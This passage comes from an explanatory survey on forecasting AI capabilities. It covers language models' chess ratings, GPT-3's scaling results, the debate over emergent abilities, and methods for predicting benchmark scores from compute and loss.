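### Puzzles and whole games

A network can also do well on a chess benchmark without being able to play chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, on 13 million positions paired with their best moves, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. It processed 500 billion characters in training, which took about 7.5×10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/4,200 of GPT-3's training compute. On a set of checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found a correct move 85% of the time, compared with 28% for the base version of ChessGPT, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

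Tang also trained a version on 54,681 positions from complete games between copies of Stockfish. It got 2% of the puzzle positions right, and only 28% of its moves were legal. This version had a twentieth of the training compute and far fewer positions, so the type of data can't take all the blame. But Tang's main point, that puzzle scores may reflect pattern-matching more than an understanding of chess, gets support from another model, C1-4B. Its developers reported that it found the first move in 48% of puzzles. When the developers of QUEEN, a chess model from October 2026, had C1-4B play 32 full games against engines, it lost every one. (The weakest of those engines had a rating of nearly 2,000, so a casual player would have done no better.)

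### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many new models had been trained to reason at length before answering. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% of them by failing to follow the instructions, such as by repeatedly giving an illegal move. Reasoning models won 45%.

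GPT-4o won one of its 30 games against the random opponent and drew 27. With Dynomight's prompts, the same chat model had played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The format of *LLM CHESS* helps explain the difference. A model can request the board or a list of legal moves, but it isn't given the moves that led to the position, and it must write its own move as only a starting and a finishing square. Kolasani and colleagues chose this setup to test reasoning and instruction following, but it removes the kind of text from which a language model has learned most of its chess.

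The amount of reasoning also mattered. When OpenAI's o4-mini went from low to medium reasoning effort, serious blunders fell from 11% of its moves to 4%. The model used the extra computation while playing, so its training compute was the same in both tests.

Kolasani and colleagues then had the best models play a chess engine with an adjustable rating. OpenAI's o3, at low effort, had the highest Elo at 758, only slightly above the average player on chess.com. A forecaster who had extrapolated from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's 1,750 in 2023 would have expected a much higher rating from a model released in 2025.

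Two question sets test chess ability without requiring a model to play a whole game. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) has separate questions on where pieces can move, tactical patterns, short combinations, who stands better and what a commentator would say about a position. The models it tested had weaknesses in all five areas, not only in identifying legal moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 newly generated positions, each with one best move to find. No frontier model reached 40% when Epoch AI published it in December 2025. Five human players, most rated between 1,700 and 2,400, scored 40% to 75% on samples of 20 positions.

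General models had improved at chess by October 2026. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, the paper that introduced QUEEN, gives ratings of 2,201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort. QUEEN reached 2,697 with about 4 billion parameters, which according to the paper is about a thousandth of the size of the frontier models it beat.

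Unlike the other models, QUEEN relies on a powerful chess engine, Leela Chess Zero. QUEEN's developers connected a language model of 3 billion parameters to Leela's neural network and trained the language model to read Leela's internal representation of the board. After the first round of training in explaining its moves, the combined model had a rating of 1,782. A version that received the position as text, without Leela, was rated 514, and so was a version that had Leela but skipped the training in reading its representation. The paper gives the same rating to C1-4B, which lost all 32 games. Leela supplied most of the chess knowledge, so any estimate of the compute behind QUEEN should include the compute used to produce Leela.

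### Ratings that don't belong on one graph

The chess ratings above come from several different pools of opponents, and the same model can get very different numbers:

| Model | Lower rating | Higher rating | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessLLM | 1,530 | 1,788 | Method of calculation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,869 | 2,201 | Test conditions and rating scale |
| 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | 2,895 | Opponents: bots or people |

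Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, ChessLLM, and called its chess rating of 1,788 "professional-level". They updated the rating after each game by an amount they did not disclose. Tang recalculated it from the overall results against Stockfish and got 1,530. In those games, ChessLLM had ten tries at each move.

The lower figure for Gemini comes from the AI Chess Leaderboard, as reported by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The higher one comes from the QUEEN paper, which ties its scale to Lichess ratings. Players of the same strength tend to have higher ratings on Lichess than on chess.com, so o3's 758 would probably be somewhat higher on Lichess. The gap of nearly 1,000 points between o3 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct therefore reflects differences in rating scale, prompt and rules as well as a real difference in play.

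Each model in the QUEEN paper played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines, which adds to the uncertainty in the ratings. For Gemini, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of about 175 points either way. Chance is very unlikely to explain QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points, but it could explain Gemini's 130-point lead over Sol.

### When compute does predict strength

Playing strength can follow compute closely if nothing else changes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides some evidence of this, reporting that OpenAI's larger base models in the GPT-4 family found the right move in chess puzzles more often than the smaller ones, before any training on puzzles.

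Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself. On every board size, strength stayed flat while play was close to random, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and leveled off at perfect play.

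On the rising part of the curve, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the compute therefore added 500 × log10(2), or about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for the same progress along the curve. Jones used these regularities to predict how well networks would play on larger boards from small-board experiments that took little compute.

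Junkin and Nathanson trained two chess networks with the same number of parameters and training steps, and one ended up about 500 rating points stronger, mainly because the networks' inputs differed. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a 500-point gain took ten times the compute when all the networks learned by the same method, from games they generated themselves, and played under the same conditions.

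## GPT-3: predictable loss, unexpected abilities

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and disclosed far more about it than about the later models that people tested at chess. It published the sizes, the amount of training data and the scores of eight models that differed in little except scale.

### Before the release

Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper gives a curve of the same kind:

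L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the curve gives a loss of 1.73. GPT-3's actual loss was only slightly higher.

People were much less sure how useful a lower loss would be. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen admits to having expected the gains to run out. The largest language models before GPT-3, such as Microsoft's Turing-NLG with 17 billion parameters, had looked underwhelming, and Branwen thought it might be hard to justify going beyond about 100 billion. Branwen says many others also expected diminishing returns. But Branwen was recalling this after GPT-3 came out, and nobody seems to have surveyed researchers beforehand.

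### Eight models, one recipe

The eight models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens, so training compute rose in proportion to size, from about 2×10^20 to 3×10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI then tested the models without further training. Each prompt contained a question, either alone (zero-shot) or after one solved example (one-shot) or several, typically ten to a hundred (few-shot). A few-shot prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with a country whose capital was missing. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64% correctly with no examples, 68% with one and 71% in the few-shot setting.

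*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Accuracy rose with model size in all three conditions, and faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-3 beat models trained specifically for some tasks, though not on SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests.

Individual tasks behaved very differently from one another. The table compares guessing the last word of a passage (the LAMBADA test, with no examples) with adding two three-digit numbers (with fifty examples):

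| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Last word of a passage | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2×10^20 | 42.7% | under 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 5×10^21 | 67.1% | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2×10^22 | 72.5% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3×10^23 | 76.2% | 80% |

A forecaster who had seen only the first three rows could have drawn a straight line through the second and third, with compute on a logarithmic scale. For the largest model, that line would have predicted 81% on the last-word test, five points too high, and about 20% on addition, sixty points too low.

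Two-digit addition rose earlier. The six smallest models got less than 20% right, the 13-billion-parameter model more than half, and GPT-3 all of it.

The jump in three-digit addition may look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters. That is a gap of more than thirteenfold in compute, whereas each of the smaller models was at most about three times the size of the one before. Researchers later disputed how much of such a jump is due to how the answers are scored. Either way, a forecaster in early 2020 could have learned little from the smaller models about whether GPT-3 would be able to add.

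### Was it a disappointment?

Within days of GPT-3's release, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) argued in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that GPT-2 had already shown that surprising things happen when a transformer gets bigger, and that GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale. In the blogger's view, the main novelty of the GPT-3 paper was putting examples in the prompt, and on SuperGLUE one example helped but more added little.

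The blogger nostalgebraist thought addition was a particularly bad test of learning from examples. If GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from its training text, it needed the examples only to recognize the task, and nobody who can add needs fifty examples for that. If it was instead working out an unfamiliar system of rules from the prompt, it had a general reasoning ability that would be astonishing in a language model, and OpenAI would surely have emphasized it more. nostalgebraist was impressed instead that GPT-3 used an invented word, "farduddle", correctly in a sentence after being given its definition. GPT-3 had succeeded all six times OpenAI tried this kind of task, but OpenAI had not tested a larger sample or compared model sizes.

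In a longer draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist argues that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. The main evidence is that BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, could be fine-tuned on a task to score about as well as GPT-3 did from a few-shot prompt on most of OpenAI's tests. So either GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores showed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little ability.

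To do well on a few-shot test, a model has to guess what the tester wants and also be able to do it. Larger models tend to improve at both, so the rise in few-shot scores overstates how fast the underlying ability grows, even though each score may understate the ability itself.

This is a strong criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle how to read the addition result.

 

The 13-billion-parameter model's 8% score could mean that it had a weak ability to add, which scale then made reliable, or that it mostly lacked the ability. Few-shot scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but fine-tuning the smaller models on addition would help.

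In a later review of the first post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, because it had been worth finding out what happens at that scale. The blogger still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted having been too confident about it.

### Branwen's case for more surprises

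Branwen drew the opposite lesson from the same results, arguing that a model that predicts text well enough must eventually pick up whatever produced the text, including arithmetic and reasoning. On this view, the abilities that matter most may make very little difference to the loss. One example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always getting such a pronoun right, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. That would hardly show on a loss curve, though any reader would notice the improvement at once.

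In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen also calculated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would lower it to 1.24, a further fall of almost 30%. The first comparison mixes units, because the 3.3 is in bits, which use a base-2 logarithm, and the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses the natural logarithm. Converted to natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by only a quarter. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's argument, because the next percentage fall would be slightly larger than the one that had just produced so many new abilities.

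Branwen didn't know what those abilities would be. When the essay turns to whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, Branwen writes "Not that I know of", and gives the same answer about future models. The essay's nearest thing to a forecast, made by "eyeballing the graphs", is that models would solve many benchmarks, including the pronoun test WinoGrande, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

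Both writers accepted that loss would keep falling. They disagreed about whether a feasible increase in compute would make models noticeably more capable, and the scaling laws gave no way to predict this.

Opinion soon moved toward Branwen's view. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper, that within half a year people were marveling at the model's output and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along, and that by 2022 the result seemed too obvious to be interesting. Branwen is not a neutral source, but *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which is more detached, supports part of this account. It summarizes a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities had come from scale alone, including one who compared the steady improvement to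 a law of physics.

### Finnveden's extrapolation

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast benchmark scores from scale by calculation instead of by eye. His forum post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* is the clearest early attempt to do so.

Finnveden used the two-step method, with loss in between, instead of plotting scores directly against model size. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for their size. The small models were therefore unusually good compared with the largest, and a line through the scores would have been too flat. He assumed that models with the same loss would score the same, whether they had reached that loss through size or through data.

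To compare different kinds of test, he put the few-shot scores on a common scale:

normalized score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a four-choice test with a maximum of 100%, for example, a score of 55% becomes (55 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 40%. He guessed some of the maximums, setting them about 5% above human scores where those were available and picking a somewhat arbitrary number for translation.

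He then grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories and gave each category equal weight. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, so in a simple average its sudden rise made overall progress seem to accelerate. With equal weights, most of that acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results would have predicted.

Finnveden fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the scores, both against the logarithm of the loss. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and is steepest at 50%. He thought it was the better median guess, though more likely to be too low than too high, and expected the straight line to overestimate performance above 90%. He left arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI out of the linear fits because their scores clearly didn't follow straight lines. ANLI is a reasoning test whose questions people wrote specifically to fool language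 models. He didn't fit a sigmoid to ANLI either, because GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it.

The last step was to turn loss back into compute. Finnveden used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues for the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens until it stops improving:

L = [(6.4×10^13 / N)^0.738 + 1.8×10^13 / D]^0.103

For any target loss, some combination of N and D minimizes the compute, 6ND. In these combinations, data grows as N^0.74, and a model with a trillion parameters is trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also had a simpler formula that predicted loss directly from compute, but beyond about a trillion parameters it predicted losses lower than the formula above allows. Finnveden therefore trusted the more pessimistic formula.

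He concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute were enough, thought 10,000 times might be, and considered it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times would be. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware could reduce the cost of that last increase from $100 billion or more to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. He thought a model that good could easily be adapted to customer service or routine research assistance, but would probably not automate most human work.

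### The check against PaLM

In April 2022, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced a Google model with 540 billion parameters in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Google had trained it on 780 billion tokens, which works out to about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden tested his curves by adding PaLM's scores to the old graph without refitting the sigmoids, which he had fitted only to the GPT-3 models.

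| Category | PaLM compared with the projection |
|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Above |
| ANLI | Large gain, with no earlier fit to compare |
| Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | On trend |
| Completing passages, pronoun tests, question answering | Below |
| Average | On trend |

The average was almost exactly right, but Finnveden warned in a follow-up against making much of it. The equal weights were arbitrary, and the overestimates and underestimates happened to cancel. Google had also improved its training methods since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the old trend was arguably a little disappointing for its compute.

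Uncertainty about PaLM's loss has the opposite effect. Google hadn't published the figure, so Finnveden inferred it from the scaling law. GPT-3's loss had been slightly higher than that law predicted. If PaLM's was too, the graph understates how well PaLM scored for its loss. The law was also out of date by then. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training a trillion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens, whereas Finnveden's formula gives 1.1 trillion. This suggested that developers could reach the same scores with less compute than he had projected.

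An eightfold increase in compute is also small for a forecast that extended to a millionfold increase. In May 2023, Finnveden added GPT-4, using an outside estimate that its training took 2×10^25 FLOP, more than sixty times GPT-3's compute. The average score was again on trend, but OpenAI had published results for only four of his twenty-odd benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the projection on grade-school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell short on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading questions that involve arithmetic.

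These checks support forecasts of average gains on familiar benchmarks, at least over one or two orders of magnitude of compute. They offer much less support for forecasts of individual tasks, and the follow-up on PaLM doesn't mention arithmetic or unscrambling words, the two categories that had risen most abruptly. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* explains why the timing of such a rise is hard to predict. When data are noisy, forecasters can't tell where an S-curve turns until they have many points beyond the turn. Before then, scores near zero are about as consistent with a rise at the next model size as with a rise at a thousand times the compute.

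Finnveden suspected that arithmetic performance had jumped because arithmetic is a narrow task that becomes easy once a model has learned the trick, and that broader abilities would improve more steadily. His method could not predict abilities that no benchmark measured. GPT-3 could write JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked, and Branwen remarked that no one would have expected this from its scores on the standard tests.

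## Sudden jumps on benchmarks, and why scores are harder to predict than loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's abrupt gain in arithmetic, in which models did no better than guessing at a task until they reached some scale, and then did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that one could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

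Researchers have since argued about whether the jumps are real or come from the way benchmarks are scored. If scoring creates a jump, forecasters might be able to predict it using a smoother measure of the same ability.

### The jumps on BIG-bench

Many of the cases come from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks. One task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. According to Wei and colleagues, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until training compute reached 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models, jumped at 10^23 FLOP.

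Another task asks for the English proverb that fits a short story. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) lists it among the tasks on which the scores of Google's PaLM models stayed roughly flat between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about nine times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter model, scored 91%.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into those where scores improved smoothly, those where scores jumped and those where no model yet did much better than guessing. About 40 fit none of these groups, often because the scores were too noisy. The sorting took judgment because "close to guessing" has no exact definition. It revealed no clear pattern that a forecaster could have used. Jumps were most common in tasks involving analogies or words with several meanings, and relatively uncommon in arithmetic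 and mathematics, where researchers had first noticed them.

The threshold for a task also varied with the training method. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, despite using more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens might explain this, but nobody had tested the two separately.

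A flat curve was also poor evidence that an ability would never appear. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that could read text in both directions. PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but used eight times the compute, scored well above chance.

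### How scoring can create a jump

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that a model's accuracy on each token can improve smoothly while its score on whole answers appears to jump.

Suppose a model's average loss on the tokens of an answer is L. Its probability of getting any one of them right is then about p = e^(−L). If the answer has k tokens, the scoring rule requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent, then

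accuracy ≈ p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising the per-token figure from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the score, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. The size of the test also matters, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear unable to do the task at all.

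Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they had to change to correct each answer, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also tried keeping the all-or-nothing rule and adding many more questions, and then even the smallest model scored above chance.

They also found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified on BIG-bench. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those rules. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures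 how far the probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

In another experiment, the researchers created jumps on purpose. Image classifiers that improved steadily with size appeared to improve abruptly when they were scored on whether they classified several images in a row correctly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced every reported jump.

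Wei and colleagues had already found some of the same evidence. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved with model size even while its score was no better than chance. They also tried scoring rules that give partial credit for text resembling the target, but the jump remained on three tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that scores under two of these rules, BLEU and ROUGE, also change abruptly. In their simulations, a small rise in the rate of wrong tokens makes both scores fall sharply. The remaining jumps are therefore weak evidence for either side.

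### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Even when a jump in benchmark results comes from the scoring method, users may still experience a jump. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In the chess tests, about 99.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves were legal, yet 16% of its games against Stockfish contained an illegal move. All-or-nothing scoring is right for such uses, and a smooth measure is useful mainly as a step toward predicting the all-or-nothing score.

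Converting per-token accuracy into a score for whole answers magnifies forecasting errors. If a forecaster predicts a per-token accuracy of 92% and the true figure is 95%, the forecast is off by three points. For a ten-token answer, the predicted score is 43% and the actual score is 60%, an error of 17 points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that they could not examine some of the models for which other researchers had reported them. Later research has found abrupt changes that smoother scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows models through training and plots their results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, against pretraining loss. Accuracy began to rise only after loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in two smoother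 measures, the Brier score and the average probability of the correct choice.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two groups, one much better than the other. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring caused this split, the paper also measured the highest loss on any single token of each answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. In a case like this, even someone who knew the training compute and method exactly could only give the probability that a model would learn the skill.

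*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp transitions within single training runs, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

### From likelihood to accuracy in four steps

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the length of the answer can't explain why their scores are hard to predict. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues, a larger group that again included Miranda and Koyejo, traced the calculation that turns a model's loss on a question into a score:

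1. The model gives the correct answer a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of its probability among all the text the model could have produced. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed choices gives the correct answer's share among them. This is called renormalizing.
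4. The model gets one point if the correct answer has the largest share, and otherwise none.

They applied these steps to five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score at each step tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, log-likelihood had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Exponentiating made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. After renormalizing, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the shares into right and wrong answers lowered the figure further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

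The loss on the correct answer doesn't depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, but the benchmark score does. With invented probabilities for one four-choice question, three models of increasing size might look like this:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
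| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 4.61 | 3.51 | 2.12 |
| Correct answer's share of the listed choices | 50% | 38% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss improves at every step. The medium model triples the probability of the correct answer, but the probability of one wrong answer rises faster, so the model gets the question wrong. This error could not be predicted from the loss alone.

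Schaeffer and colleagues found that in real models, correct and incorrect answers usually gain probability together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models get better at recognizing any plausible answer. Even when the probability of the correct answer was the same, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues had earlier noticed that LaMDA's loss fell on both right and wrong answers on three BIG-bench tasks, and that accuracy rose once the two losses began to separate.

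The Brier score doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, it also gets worse for the medium model. It can turn a jump in the average into a gradual improvement, as it did for LaMDA, but it still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching from accuracy to the Brier score recovered little of the lost correlation with compute.

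The fall from 90% to 40% applies to individual questions, and some of the noise should cancel when a benchmark averages over thousands of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't cancel fully, because extra probability on a wrong answer matters only if that answer is close to overtaking the right one. They suggest predicting the probability of every choice on every question, but don't show that anyone can do this accurately.

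### Testing forecasts on models that already exist

A back-test fits a forecasting method to some models and checks its predictions against larger ones whose scores are already known. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this for BIG-bench and MMLU with 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI used the two-step method, with an S-curve for the second step.

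When the held-out models had up to ten times the compute of those used in the fit, the average error for overall benchmark performance was 6 percentage points. The error grew as the forecasts extrapolated further in compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but the error was far larger on some tasks, especially with multiple-choice scoring. The method also needed some models that had already begun to improve, so it could not have given much warning of a jump from near zero.

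Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3 had shown the same difference between averages and single tasks, with far fewer models. Epoch AI thinks performance looked so unpredictable in earlier studies partly because they included few models.

The Allen Institute for AI could control the training itself, whereas Epoch AI had to combine models from different developers. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two large models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, made with the same data and architecture. Training all the small models took 5.2×10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two large ones.

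They also used the two-step method with an S-curve, but predicted the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark instead of general pretraining loss. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which had about 200 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder, the results included:

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85.3% | 83.2% |
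| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The predictions for both large models were within about two points on four of the eight benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The two ARC forecasts were poor because the predicted loss was too high, and the curve then gave too low an accuracy even for that loss.

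The MMLU result is impressive, but two choices made the prediction easier. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks on which the small models did not improve steadily. They also had the models rate the text of each answer separately, instead of showing all the options and asking for a letter. Models generally can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder would have given almost no information about when that ability appears.

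### How many tasks are predictable?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported that performance scales reliably. After a simple transformation of the loss, the score followed a straight line on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, improved abruptly, or got worse with scale over at least part of the range.

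The 61% includes S-shaped improvement, which Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI and Bhagia and colleagues both fitted S-curves, so the 61% is not the rate at which forecasts fail. It does show that a forecaster can't assume scores on a new task will improve predictably just because MMLU scores did.

Scores on the same task can also follow different patterns in different studies. In one study, larger models did not consistently do better on CommonsenseQA, but in another, the scores followed a clean trend. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, apparently because the models it tested covered too narrow a range of loss.

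Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on questions about conversations. For the same models and answers, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code.

Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models with the same training data and equal pretraining loss had similar abilities, even when their architectures and tokenizers differed. This helps explain why Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores well on several benchmarks, since their large and small models were trained with the same recipe.

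Some forecasters predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple power law relates compute to the logarithm of accuracy, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. The direct method avoids compounding the errors of two steps, but like the two-step method, it needs small models that already do better than chance.

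### Learning to forecast from past training runs

The methods above all assume a particular shape of curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to learn how scores on 66 tasks tend to develop. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

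The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Standard S-curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The network's intervals were also about the right width, since those meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%.

These figures are lower than Epoch AI's 6 points partly because the problem is easier. The network predicts one model's scores over a fivefold increase in compute, given that model's earlier scores. Some scores also barely changed. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. A version given only past scores, and no information about loss, did nearly as well on MMLU, with an error of 2.1. The token probabilities helped more on other tasks, cutting the error on HellaSwag from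 0.9 points to 0.5.

### Reading a model's predictions on worked solutions

A score of zero doesn't show whether a model is close to solving a problem. Patel and colleagues, who had found that loss on web text ranked reasoning models poorly, tried to measure this by having each model read a correct solution and predict it one token at a time. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still assign high probability to the crucial steps.

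They used these predictions to calculate 80 measures, such as how often a model's first guess matched the solution on rare words. The best combinations ranked the 18 reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. No single measure was nearly as good, and the best one chosen without using the benchmark being predicted reached 0.54.

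A ranking doesn't predict what any model will score. Patel and colleagues also tried forecasting later scores from early points in a training run. Forecasts using their measures had about half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold increase in compute. All these results depend on having good solutions for the models to read. In the ranking experiment, three strong open models wrote the solutions.

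### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, also use worked solutions, but they measure accuracy directly. They make each problem easier by helping the small models, and then work out how the models would do without help.

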